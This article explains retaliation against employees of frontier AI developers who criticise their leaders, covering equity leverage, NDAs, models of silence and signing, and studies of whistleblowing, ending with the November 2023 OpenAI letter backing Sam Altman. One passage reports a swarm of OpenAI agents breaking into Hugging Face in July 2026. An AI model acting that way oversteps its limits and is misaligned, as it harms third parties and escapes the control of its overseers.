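# Retaliation against AI company employees who criticise their leaders, and its effect on dissent and whistleblowing

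## What is retaliation, and why does it matter whether AI company staff can speak?

Retaliation is harm that an employer does to an employee for criticising, complaining about or reporting something. It includes exclusion, demotion, dismissal, lawsuits and the loss of equity (an ownership stake in the company). In the AI industry, the question arises mostly at frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their staff often see what could go wrong with a model before any regulator or journalist does, but they depend on the companies' leaders for their pay, equity and quite possibly their next job.

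### What insiders know

Anyone can try a released AI model and read what its maker publishes about it, but employees also work with unreleased models, see unpublished test results, and hear from colleagues when something has gone wrong. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this point in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies hold a great deal of non-public information about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, but have only weak obligations to share some of it with governments and none to share it with civil society. They argued that until governments oversee these companies effectively, hardly anyone except the people who work there, or used to, can make them answer to the public.

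Trade secrecy and other intellectual property protections also often keep crucial information from outsiders. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats this as the most important reason to pay attention to whistleblowers in AI.

In July 2026, for example, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the software company Hugging Face, and further incidents came to light afterwards. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, Koch (2026) says OpenAI kept at least one of these incidents quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it. All three writers help whistleblowers, so they are not neutral, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded the delay: "We have not been as fast as we would have liked." During those weeks, most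 of the people who knew about the incident presumably worked for OpenAI.

Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get*, in which an outside safety researcher tries to estimate insiders' advantage, points out that even employees lack access to some of the risk-relevant information their industry holds. A worried engineer may know about one part of a risk and misjudge the rest.

### Dissent, whistleblowing, leaking

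An invented case helps distinguish the terms. Ines tests models at a company called Halden and finds that a model due for release next week gives far more help with making a pathogen than Halden has told the public.

*Internal dissent* is disagreement voiced inside the company, to colleagues, managers, executives or the board. Ines would be dissenting internally if she wrote in a staff channel that the release should wait. *Whistleblowing* is when an insider discloses wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the company. She would be doing this if she sent her test results to the board's safety committee or to a regulator. *Leaking* is passing confidential information to outsiders without permission, whatever the motive. A colleague who tells a reporter the launch date because he enjoys being a source has only leaked. If Ines gives the same reporter her test results,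 she has both leaked and blown the whistle, and in many real disputes much depends on which of the two words people use.

Suppose her manager then takes her off the testing team because of what she wrote in the staff channel. That is *retaliation*. If he had already planned to move her for other reasons, it would be a reorganisation. A month later, her neighbour Tom finds a similar fault and keeps it to himself. This is the *chilling effect*, in which people who have not been punished stay quiet because they fear they could be next. Cortese, Hong and Lin (2025), in *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers*, argue that fear of legal, financial and reputational consequences can deter insiders even when there has been no direct retaliation.

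What an employee criticises also matters. "This model needs another month of testing" criticises a product decision, and at most technology companies raising such an objection is part of the job. "We should not promise safety tests and then shorten them" criticises company policy, which more people have a stake in defending. "The chief executive misleads the board" criticises a named leader. More testing won't settle that claim, and the leader may control the critic's pay. Staff who argue freely about release dates may therefore still be afraid to say what they think of their chief executive. This matters when interpreting the letter that most OpenAI staff signed in November 2023, demanding Altman's return after the board dismissed him.

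### Where a worried employee can go

Whistleblowers often report inside their organisation first and go outside it later. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, covering 1978 to 2020 and 15 industries. Half of the first reports went to someone inside the organisation, while at least 83% of the last reports went to someone outside it.

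Most people raise a concern with **colleagues** first. The risk of retaliation is small, though chat messages are kept and colleagues may repeat what they hear. Colleagues can't stop a release, but they can say whether the concern is sound. That is useful because roughly half the respondents in a survey of frontier-lab insiders, described in The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, doubted their ability to judge whether something they had observed was a serious cause for concern.

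A manager can fix an ordinary fault within a day, but reporting a problem is harder when it stems from the manager's own decision. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) describes a hypothetical engineer who finds a severe safety flaw, while the research lead wants to go ahead with the release and threatens to fire anyone who speaks up. *Call on AI Companies* reports that three quarters of those who won awards from the whistleblower programme of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, had still raised the problem internally first.

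Executives can delay a launch or change a policy. But employees who write to them with a complaint identify themselves to the people who decide on promotions, and who may be the subject of the complaint.

**The board** can overrule and replace executives, but it mostly knows what they choose to pass on. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) calls this information gap between the board and senior management "extremely consequential", so a well-founded report from an employee can matter a great deal. To send one, however, the employee has to bypass their managers, and reaching the board doesn't guarantee a result. In 2024 a Microsoft engineer told the board and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, that the company's image generator was producing violent pictures alongside images of children. According to Cortese and colleagues, Microsoft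 allegedly went on marketing the product without significant changes.

**A regulator** can investigate and, where a law applies, punish. But much of what alarms AI staff breaks no law, and LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* notes that the main California statute doesn't protect reports of such conduct. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, says that one fear keeping employees from notifying the US government of dangerous activities is having to surrender their equity. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that whistleblower protections are generally stronger in the public sector, while private companies build most of the large models.

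**A third-party evaluator** is an outside organisation that examines a company's models or safety practices. One example is METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI. Evaluators have the technical skill to check claims that a journalist would have to take on trust, but they see only what the company agrees to show them. Employees who talk to them are in an uncertain position. *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* sorts disclosures into those made to the employer, those made to a government body, and public ones. It counts anything told to any other outsider as public, so telling an evaluator falls into the same category as telling a newspaper. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) expects some employees to censor themselves in front of outside reviewers because they fear breaching their confidentiality agreements. A rising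 company valuation can also lead employees who hold shares to censor themselves, because they gain from it.

The press reaches the public, including people a company hopes to hire. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, thinks outside criticism works in large part because companies fear that their staff will decide they are on the wrong side and that potential recruits will hear the criticism. A source who gives the press confidential documents risks dismissal and a lawsuit, and anonymity protects them only as long as the company can't identify them.

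**Resigning with a public statement** removes the threat of dismissal, but the employee loses access to new information and, usually, any claim to equity not yet earned. Promises of confidentiality generally still apply. Such a resignation can attract considerable attention. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that lawmakers took notice when an Anthropic researcher resigned in 2026 with dire warnings about AI.

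Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied suffered retaliation, and between 43% and 57% suffered damage to their careers (the ranges reflect cases with missing information). For 17% to 30%, the effect on their careers was positive. These are all famous cases, none later than 2020, and famous cases probably involve more conflict than others. The figures make fear of speaking up look reasonable, but they are not a reliable estimate of the risk to an engineer at OpenAI.

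### What the company holds

Most American employees work *at will*, which means that their employer may dismiss them without notice for any reason the law does not forbid. An employee who suspects retaliation usually has to show that they were dismissed for a forbidden reason.

Equity makes dismissal much more expensive. Technology companies commonly pay part of a salary in shares, or in options to buy shares at a fixed price, and the employee earns them gradually. Equity already earned is *vested*; the part that the employee can still earn only by staying is *unvested*. SmartAsset's *OpenAI Employee Stock Compensation* works through a typical award of 20,000 shares over four years with a "one-year cliff", before which nothing vests (terms at OpenAI can differ from one award to another):

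| Employee leaves after | Shares kept | Shares lost |
|---|---|---|
| 11 months | 0 | 20,000 |
| 12 months | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| 24 months | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 48 months | 20,000 | 0 |

An at-will employer can choose the date. Somebody who annoys a manager in the eleventh month has the whole award at risk.

Even vested shares in a private company are hard to sell, because they don't trade on a stock exchange. Their owner may be rich on paper but unable to pay a deposit on a flat. Owners usually sell through a stock market listing, a private sale that the company permits, or a *tender offer*, an arranged sale in which staff may sell some of their shares to investors or back to the company. Yicai's *OpenAI回购70亿美元员工股份* (2026) reported that OpenAI bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees in August 2026, at a valuation of $852 billion. In earlier rounds, OpenAI had invited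 investors such as SoftBank to buy. A company that decides when to hold these sales and who can take part has power even over people who left years ago.

The sums are large enough to matter to almost anyone. OpenAI's London subsidiary had 110 employees in 2025 and recorded £87 million in pay and £168 million in share-based compensation, according to Dagens PS's *OpenAI-anställda får 30 miljoner var*. About two thirds of their compensation was therefore in a form they could not freely spend.

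Anthropic's position changed when its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Its roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held $232 billion in equity (Compton, 2026), an average of about $44 million each, though early hires surely hold far more than recent ones. They still can't sell at will. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, employees can sell 10% of their shares on the first day and another 35% after the first quarterly results. After that, they can sell only through plans fixed in advance, with a 60-day wait for many. Still, a company has less leverage over a critic when a published timetable covers the whole workforce than when it can withhold an invitation to sell.

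Contracts add two restrictions that people often confuse. A *non-disclosure agreement* (NDA) forbids an employee from revealing confidential information. A *non-disparagement agreement* forbids criticism of the company, even if every word is true and the facts are public. If Ines has signed only an NDA, she may call Halden reckless on television as long as she doesn't reveal the test results. If she has also signed a non-disparagement agreement, she may not call it reckless at all, even if she relies only on Halden's press releases. Nearly every technology company has good reason to want an NDA, but a safety reason for banning true criticism is much harder to find. *A Right to Warn* asked companies to give up such bans where the criticism concerns risk, and to stop using vested equity as a threat.

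Retaliation can also hurt an employee's chances of getting another job. Beri and Baker describe the AI industry as relatively tight-knit, with serious social consequences for anyone who reports on an employer. A lukewarm reference or a remark at a party may do as much damage as a formal sanction, and the employee will probably never hear of it.

### Silence and secrets

All this makes fear plausible, but it is hard to measure because silence leaves no record. Beri and Baker acknowledge that cases in which nobody reported the wrongdoing often stay out of public view, so their sample contains only people who spoke. Outsiders can't distinguish an employee who kept quiet out of fear from one who had no complaint, or who was silent out of loyalty or doubt about their own judgement. The signatures on *A Right to Warn* are about the closest that public documents come to showing this fear, since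 all four signatories then working at OpenAI withheld their names. Nobody knows how many of their colleagues agreed with the letter but would not sign it even anonymously.

The other difficulty is that companies have real secrets. A rival would pay well for a training method, and a description of how to get pathogen advice out of a model could do harm whoever had it. The signatories of *A Right to Warn* accepted this and wanted trade secrets protected. So a company that dismisses a critic for mishandling information may be giving its true reason or a *pretext*, a stated reason that hides the real one. When OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026, it said that they had broken clear policies on sensitive information. They denied it, and one of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in his exit call the company had accused him of "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".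 The three said that their job mandates covered talking to such organisations.

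## How does fear of retaliation change what employees say?

Fear can keep an employee silent, and it can also make her say things she doesn't believe. Silence is the easier of the two to model. Sussek, in research on corporate misconduct, writes that information can stay hidden when the expected cost of disclosing it exceeds what the employee is willing or able to bear. Written out in full, the rule is that an employee speaks when

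*(chance that speaking changes something × what the change is worth to her) + the worth of having spoken*

is greater than

*chance of retaliation × what she would lose.*

An employee may gain something from speaking up even if nobody listens, such as a clear conscience or the respect of people she admires.

### The price of an objection

Ines, the tester at the invented company Halden, wants to object to next week's release. She holds $2 million in unvested equity and thinks there is a 5% chance that Halden would dismiss her for objecting, which gives the objection an expected cost of $100,000. She thinks it has a 10% chance of delaying the release. She would pay $300,000 for a guaranteed delay, so a 10% chance of one is worth $30,000 to her. She would pay another $40,000 to be able to say later that she had tried. Objecting is therefore worth $70,000 to her, and she keeps quiet because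 that is less than the expected cost.

With these values, she would speak if her stake were below $1.4 million ($70,000 divided by 5%). Two years ago, when investors valued Halden at half as much, her equity was worth $1 million, so the same objection would have cost her $50,000 and she would have made it. Even if the model is just as dangerous and her manager just as tolerant as before, the rise in the share price is enough to keep her from speaking.

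Most people would find this gamble worse than its average cost suggests. Suppose Ines has $200,000 apart from her equity, and that every halving of her wealth hurts her equally (economists call this logarithmic utility). She would then give up about $249,000 to avoid the 5% risk, because the bad outcome would take ten elevenths of her wealth. If the company can also cancel her vested shares or stop her from selling them, she would give up even more.

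Senior employees lose more by speaking up, but their objections are also more useful. An objection that costs Ines $100,000 costs a research lead with $10 million at stake $500,000. That is five times as much, so even if managers are twice as likely to listen to the research lead, she has more reason than Ines to stay quiet, unless she is so hard to replace that nobody would dare dismiss her. The *Global Integrity Report*, a survey by the consultancy EY, is consistent with this. Over two years, 43% of board members chose not to report a concern about misconduct, against 19% of employees. Four in ten board members had suffered retaliation or seen it happen, against 16% of employees. But board members probably also come across more misconduct, so the survey doesn't show that they stay silent about a larger share of it.

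The rule also explains why employees sometimes stay silent even when they have little fear. If ten testers know about the same fault, all ten benefit from a safer release if any one of them objects, but only the one who objects takes the risk. Each may therefore wait for another to object.

### Beliefs that nobody checks

Hardly anyone at work calculates whether speaking up is worth the risk. *Implicit Voice Theories* (Detert and Edmondson, 2011) examines what people may use instead, which is a set of taken-for-granted beliefs about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate. In the first of its four studies, interviews at a large corporation suggested that these beliefs kept people from making even suggestions meant to help the company. The second study used a survey to examine whether the beliefs were common elsewhere, and the last two developed questionnaires to measure five of them. The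 answers helped predict workplace silence beyond what other explanations could.

A reader's summary, From the pages' *Implicit voice theories* (2012), lists the five beliefs. Two are that the boss identifies with whatever the employee wants to criticise and will take it personally, and that speaking up damages careers. The other three are that employees shouldn't speak without solid data or a solution, go over the boss's head, or embarrass the boss in front of others.

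Correlations like these can't prove that the beliefs cause the silence, since someone who has kept quiet for years may adopt a belief that justifies it. But if the beliefs do cause some of the silence, a company that has never punished anyone could still have frightened staff, and a new policy against retaliation might change very little. Employees act on the risk they imagine, and they may have formed their idea of it at a previous job.

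### Saying what one doesn't think

Employees can't always avoid taking a position by staying silent. When a colleague brings round a letter and everyone can see who has signed, not signing also conveys a view. Employees under this pressure may express a view they don't hold, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. His book *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*, defines it as "the selection of a public preference that differs from one's private preference". A private preference is the one a person would express without social pressure, and a public preference is the one she conveys to others.

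The definition excludes employees who sincerely want a leader to stay, even if their reason is money. An engineer might think the chief executive is dishonest but want him to stay because her shares would collapse without him. If she signs a letter supporting him, she isn't falsifying her preference, because she cares more about the money than about his dishonesty. She would be falsifying it if she wanted him gone and signed because her manager would notice a missing name.

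People who hide their views also mislead one another. If Halden's head of research asks a meeting of twelve whether anyone objects to the release, nine might have doubts, but each sees eleven calm faces and concludes that she is nearly alone. Psychologists call this *pluralistic ignorance*: most members of a group privately reject a view but wrongly believe that most of the others accept it. In the decision rule, this false belief makes an objection look more dangerous and less likely to work. An anonymous poll can correct it quickly by showing that nine of the twelve have doubts.

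Employees can also leave. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that members of a declining organisation can quit (*exit*) or complain and try to change it (*voice*). *Loyalty*, in his sense, is an attachment that keeps people from quitting straight away, which gives their complaints time to have an effect. He thought complaints were more effective when the organisation knew that the person complaining might leave. He also argued that when leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality may go first, and the organisation then loses its strongest critics.

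Employees with unvested equity lose money if they leave, and fear of retaliation discourages them from speaking up. Somebody in this position will probably stay and say nothing, and will look loyal from outside. If the most alarmed safety researchers do resign, the remaining staff will be more content on average, and a survey of them will understate the concern the company's work has caused.

### One person's nerve

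Whether someone speaks often depends on how many others already have. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) gave each person a threshold, the number or share of others who must act before she does. At that point, the benefits of joining begin, in her view, to outweigh the drawbacks. His main example was a riot, in which each person's risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows. He also meant the model to cover strikes, and expected untenured teachers to have higher thresholds for striking than tenured ones.

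Granovetter imagined a hundred people in a square, each of whom will riot once a certain number of others are rioting. These thresholds run 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, and each new rioter brings in the next until all hundred are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, nobody would follow the first person, and the riot would have one participant. The two crowds are almost identical, but he imagined newspapers blaming "a crowd of radicals" for the first riot and a lone troublemaker for the second. He warned against inferring what individuals want from what a group does.

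Let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and r(t) the share who have joined by step t. Everyone whose threshold has been reached joins at the next step, so r(t + 1) = F(r(t)). The process stops when F(r) = r, when the people who have joined are exactly those whose thresholds have been reached.

The same applies to open letters. Ten people at Halden are deciding whether to sign one asking for a delay, and each can see who has already signed. The table shows how many signatures each person needs to see before signing, with the changed threshold in bold.

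| Thresholds of the ten | Final signatures |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 6, 7, 8, never | 5 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, **5**, 6, 7, 8, never | 9 |
| 0, 1, **3**, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, never | 2 |

In the first row, five people sign the letter and then no one else does, because the sixth person wants to see six names before she signs. The team looks evenly split. In the second row, she needs to see only five names, so she signs and the next three follow in turn. The team now looks nearly unanimous, although the other nine members are just as willing to sign as before.

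The third row shows what a single dismissal might do. Suppose the third person to sign has just seen a friend lose his job, and will now sign only after three others have, rather than two. The letter stops at two signatures, and seven people who would have signed do not, even though the dismissal made only one person slightly more cautious. A chilling effect doesn't require everyone to be afraid, as long as someone who would have signed early is.

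When employees circulate a letter supporting their boss, fear mostly affects the last people to sign. Enthusiasts sign first and at little risk. As the list grows, missing names become easier to spot, and people who don't agree with the letter begin to sign to protect themselves. Macy and Evtushenko's *Threshold Models Revised*, citing Kuran, lists fear of social disapproval among the forces that collective action has to overcome. When the collective action is a show of loyalty, the same fear encourages people to join.

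Nobody can directly measure thresholds in a real workforce, and Granovetter didn't try to explain where they come from. His model shows that a group's behaviour can be lopsided even when its members' opinions aren't, but determining whether that happened in a particular company requires other evidence.

### What 950 signatures prove

Suppose 950 of a company's 1,000 employees sign a public letter backing the chief executive. How many of them support him? Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, says how far each signature should move an outsider:

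*odds that a signer is a supporter = odds before seeing the signature × (chance that a supporter signs ÷ chance that a non-supporter signs)*

If supporters always sign and nine in ten non-supporters also sign, the last fraction is 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.11. An outsider who began at even odds should put the chance that a given signer is a supporter at just under 53%, so she learns almost nothing from the signature. If only one non-supporter in ten would sign, the fraction is 10 and she should raise her estimate from 50% to about 91%.

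The total doesn't settle which of these companies she is looking at:

| | 90% of non-supporters would sign | 10% of non-supporters would sign |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters, all of whom sign | 500 | 944 |
| Non-supporters who sign | 450 | 6 |
| Non-supporters who refuse | 50 | 50 |
| **Signatures** | **950** | **950** |

When employees fear the consequences of refusing to sign a letter supporting their chief executive, an evenly divided company can produce the same list of signatures as one almost wholly behind him. To tell the two apart, an outsider needs to know how many people signed against their own view. That requires evidence about pressure: who collected the names, who could see them, and what people expected to happen to those who refused. The letter that most OpenAI staff signed in November 2023 raises the same problem.

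A secret ballot would help because non-supporters have much less reason to vote for the chief executive if nobody can trace the vote. If 5% of them still voted for him because they distrusted the ballot's secrecy, he would now get 525 votes at the divided company and about 947 at the united one. But staff who want him to stay for the sake of their shares would vote for him in private too, so a large majority would show that they really supported him, but not that they thought he was right.

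### How often employers retaliate

The most quoted figures come from the Ethics & Compliance Initiative (ECI), which surveys employees about misconduct. According to Jaeger, 46% of employees who had reported misconduct said in ECI's 2023 global survey that they had suffered retaliation, the same share as in 2020. ECI's *The State of Speak-Up Culture* (2023) reports that, in the median of 42 countries from that survey, more than half of employees felt able to speak up without fear of retaliation.

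An earlier American edition, ECI's *Global Workplace Survey* (2018), found that 44% of those who reported misconduct had suffered retaliation, compared with 22% in 2013. Some of the increase may come from changes ECI made to its measures in 2017 (ECI, *State of Ethics Compliance in Workplace*, 2021). NELP (2019), a report from an American workers' rights group, cites a survey of over 4,000 workers in which 43% of those who had complained or tried to form a union experienced illegal retaliation. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider's study of whistleblower protection cites older academic work that found rates between 6% and 38%.

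All the employee surveys rely on employees to judge why something bad happened to them, though they can't see their managers' reasons. A poor review after a complaint may be retaliation, or it may be the review the employee would have received anyway. Without a comparison to similar employees who saw misconduct and kept quiet, nobody can tell how much of the 46% resulted from the complaints.

In 2011, according to the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, 65% of American workers who had seen wrongdoing reported it. Of those who didn't, 46% gave fear of retaliation as the reason, which is about one in six of all witnesses. Ethisphere's *2025 E&C Program Trends & Employee Perceptions* (2025) puts the share of witnesses who don't report at half, based on more than 1.2 million responses from 98 companies. Ethisphere sells services to compliance departments, and companies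 that let it survey their staff are unlikely to be typical.

### What happened to people who exposed fraud

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) is the classic study of what retaliation looks like when the stakes are high. The researchers took securities lawsuits against large American companies from 1996 to 2004, filtered out the frivolous ones, and read hundreds of news articles on each of the remaining 216 to find out who first brought the alleged fraud to light. In 27 cases it was an employee.

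In a study by Dyck and colleagues, 82% of the employee whistleblowers whose names became public said that the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly altered their duties. The study's percentages imply that this was fourteen of seventeen people. Many told reporters, "If I had to do it over again, I wouldn't." The paper gives two different figures, 37% and 45%, for the share of all employee whistleblowers who hid their identity. Dyck and colleagues concluded that it was surprising that any employees talked at all.

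Seventeen people is a small group, and some of the cases are ambiguous. In 29% of the named cases the employee also sued for wrongful dismissal, and Dyck and colleagues couldn't tell whether the company had dismissed them for raising the fraud internally or whether they had exposed it in revenge for losing their jobs. The sample also leaves out everyone who stayed silent because they thought speaking up would do them too much harm. It understates that harm if their fears were justified, and if their fears were exaggerated, the named cases are a poor guide to what would have happened to them.

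The same study shows that large rewards can lead more employees to expose fraud. Under the American False Claims Act, someone who reveals fraud against the government can collect 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Three employees in the sample received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where such rewards are more likely because the government is a big customer, and 14% in other industries. Dyck and colleagues also checked whether the rewards had encouraged frivolous suits, and found a smaller share of them in healthcare than elsewhere. But they found no sign that the job protection in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, had led more employees to come forward.

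### When speaking becomes cheaper

Researchers look for changes in the risk of speaking up that are unrelated to whether employees have anything to complain about, because surveys and case histories can't show how people would have behaved with less to lose.

Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied workplace safety complaints after large increases in unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less painful but don't make a factory more dangerous. After the increases, workers filed more complaints with the regulator. Violations and penalties also rose, which suggests the new complaints had merit. The effects were concentrated at companies with weak employee relations and internal controls, where retaliation is more likely. This is probably the best evidence that fear itself silences people, since workers complained more when they had less to lose from being fired. Unemployment benefits are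 tiny next to an AI researcher's equity, though, and the size of the effect among factory workers is a poor guide to how engineers would respond.

Protection against dismissal seems to work in the same direction. For most of the twentieth century, American employers could generally dismiss staff at will, even for filing an injury claim. State by state, courts then adopted an exception that forbade employers to fire workers for such claims or for whistleblowing. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2024) found that injuries fell substantially in states that adopted the exception, and credits it with 14% of the decline in fatal injury rates between 1979 and 1994. Because the study compares states, it can't show how much of the gain came from complaints and how much from employers taking more care because they expected complaints.

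Contracts also affect what employees say. *Employee Non Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Hostead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) cites an estimate that NDAs bind about 57% of American employees, using "NDA" to cover non-disparagement agreements as well. California, New Jersey and Illinois have passed laws that stop companies from using these contracts to hide illegal conduct at work. *Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2026) examined what employees wrote on Glassdoor, an employer review website, after these laws passed.

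Across the millions of reviews the researchers had, the average rating fell by about 6% and mentions of harassment rose by 24%, according to *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026), a summary from the Upjohn Institute, where Sojourner works. Employees wrote about 8% more under "Cons" and no more than before under "Pros". They also became less likely to hide details about themselves, presumably because they were less afraid. *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022), an earlier draft, put the fall in ratings at about 5% and also found more complaints to federal agencies.

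These laws are a more likely cause of the extra criticism than the #MeToo movement. The states passed them around the time of that movement, when many people were newly willing to talk about harassment whatever their contracts said. But the extra criticism appeared particularly in industries where NDAs are common, and the fall in ratings was concentrated among companies that already had low ones. A general change in mood would not obviously produce that pattern. According to *Building Human Capital*, a working paper on workplace transparency, a separate 2025 study found that limits on NDAs also led to substantially more safety inspections that began with a whistleblower.

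### Why bother?

Employees who see no chance of changing anything may stay quiet even if speaking up is safe. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, say that employees hold back partly because they fear retaliation and partly because they aren't sure a regulator will investigate. They also point out that many don't know regulators have whistleblowing programmes.

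*Does it matter what your reasons are when deciding to disclose* covers both fear and futility as reasons for workers not to disclose a disability. Among those who had not told anyone at work, 51.9% said there was no point because nothing could be done, and 36.9% were worried about losing their job. The comparison with whistleblowing is loose, since three quarters also said they could manage without telling anyone. But it shows that a researcher who asks only about fear could easily mistake resignation for fear.

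Employees who keep quiet out of fear need a different remedy from those who think speaking up is futile. A law against retaliation reduces what Ines expects to lose if she objects. It won't help if she keeps quiet because the last three objections at Halden went unanswered. In that case, a manager who delays one release after a complaint may do more to encourage candour than a new hotline. A company can also easily silence employees by thanking them for their concerns and never acting on them.

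### Protection and false alarms

Making it safe to report may also attract people with other reasons for reporting. *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020) describes a laboratory experiment in which this happened. The 648 subjects, nearly all students at the University of Hamburg, played one of six versions of a game for money. In each of 30 rounds, a group of four was made up of an employer, an employee, a prosecutor and a bystander. The employer chose whether to misbehave, which earned her money and cost the bystander some. The employee could report her, truthfully or not. The prosecutor saw only whether there was a report and decided whether to pay for an investigation. Finally, the employer could dismiss the employee.

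Half the employees were less productive than the available replacement, so the employer had a business reason to dismiss them. In the main comparison, one version let the employer dismiss anyone, and the other barred her from dismissing an employee who had filed a report. The ranges below cover both the more and the less productive employees.

| | No protection | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Employees who reported when the employer had misbehaved | 64–76% | 89–97% |
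| Employees who reported when she had not | 14–23% | 38–81% |
| Reports that were true | 71% | 58% |
| Reports that the prosecutor investigated | 93% | 65% |
| Misbehaviour that went undetected | 29% | 38% |

Whistleblower protection led more employees to report real misbehaviour. But less productive employees also made false reports to save their jobs, prosecutors investigated fewer reports, and more misbehaviour went undetected. Employers didn't behave any better.

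Mechtenberg and colleagues then ran a version that protected the employee only if an investigation confirmed the report. False reports fell to between 5% and 19%, and 76% of all reports were true, a higher share than without any protection. Prosecutors still investigated only 79% of the reports. They seem to have distrusted protected whistleblowers more than the facts warranted.

The game also gives unusually clear evidence of retaliation. Without protection, employers dismissed 30% of the productive employees who reported and only 1% of those who did not, even though every replacement was less productive and cost the employer money. In a real company, a manager could have claimed that the employee was performing badly, but here the researchers had set everyone's productivity.

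In the version of the game that protected everyone who reported, employees lost nothing by making a false report. Real employees would have to live with their colleagues afterwards, and Mechtenberg and colleagues expect false reports to be rarer outside the laboratory for reasons like this. The field studies support them. Recorded violations rose along with complaints when unemployment benefits went up, and injuries fell when courts restricted dismissals. Those results deserve more weight than a game with average earnings of 21 euros in judging whether protection mostly produces baseless reports. The game is harder to dismiss as evidence of how recipients respond to reports, because field researchers can rarely tell which reports were true.

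### From fraud to AI risk

Some worries inside AI companies closely resemble the misconduct in these studies. If Halden told the public that its model had passed a test and Ines has results showing that it failed, an investigator can compare the statement with the results. The evidence on fraud and workplace safety should apply reasonably well to her case, because she knows something specific that others can check. She should be more likely to report it if doing so would harm her less.

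Her colleague who thinks the next model could escape human control, by contrast, is making a forecast, and capable people with the same data disagree with him. If he says nothing, he may be frightened, or he may suspect that they are right. An unspoken rule against raising problems without solid data would hold him back more than someone with proof of fraud, because it is hard to get solid data about a disaster that hasn't happened. His manager might also sincerely think he judges risk poorly and reassign him for that reason. He would call this retaliation, even though his manager would consider it good management.

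The recipient of his report may also struggle to judge it. An inspector can check a machine for a missing guardrail, but very few regulators could decide whether a lab's safety argument is sound. In the Hamburg game, prosecutors became less responsive even though an investigation always revealed the truth. A government office that received two hundred warnings about AI, with no way of ranking them, might well act on fewer than it should. Legal protection for AI whistleblowers therefore probably needs technically competent people to assess the reports, or much of the extra candour will be wasted.

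The retaliation rates in these surveys aren't a reliable guide to the rates at AI companies. A sought-after AI researcher may have equity worth millions and can often expect a rival to hire her within weeks, unlike most of the workers surveyed. She therefore has more wealth to lose if she is fired, but her livelihood is less at risk. The Glassdoor study comes closest to the situation at AI companies because it concerns contracts that restrict what current and former staff can say publicly about an employer. But the state laws covered only illegal conduct, so they don't help an engineer who wants to call a legal release reckless.

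## Did fear of retaliation make OpenAI's staff support Sam Altman in November 2023?

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Within three days, almost every employee had signed a letter threatening to leave unless he came back, and he returned on 22 November. OpenAI has since cited the letter as evidence that his staff support him. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed him, has said that people at the company were afraid to oppose him because they had seen him retaliate against critics. Some employees may have signed out of support for him and others out of fear.

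### Complaints to the board

Altman answered to the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. The board's main duty was to see that the company developed AI safely, regardless of the effect on investors. In autumn 2023 it had six members. Altman, the president Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The other three were Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University; the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley; and Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora.

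That autumn, before OpenAI had set up its reporting hotline, a few senior staff took complaints about Altman to the board. According to the Washington Post, quoted in Slashdot's *Before Sam Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Leaders Were Warned of Abusive Behavior*, they accused him of psychological abuse, setting employees against one another, and causing chaos and delays.

The Post also reported that several employees had told the board they feared retaliation. One said that Altman became hostile after hearing the employee's critical feedback, and then undermined the employee on their own team. If this happened because of the feedback, it was retaliation, though far milder than dismissal. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Altman Ouster Was Result of Drawn-Out Tensions* (2023) adds that employees approached directors warily because they feared what might happen if Altman found out.

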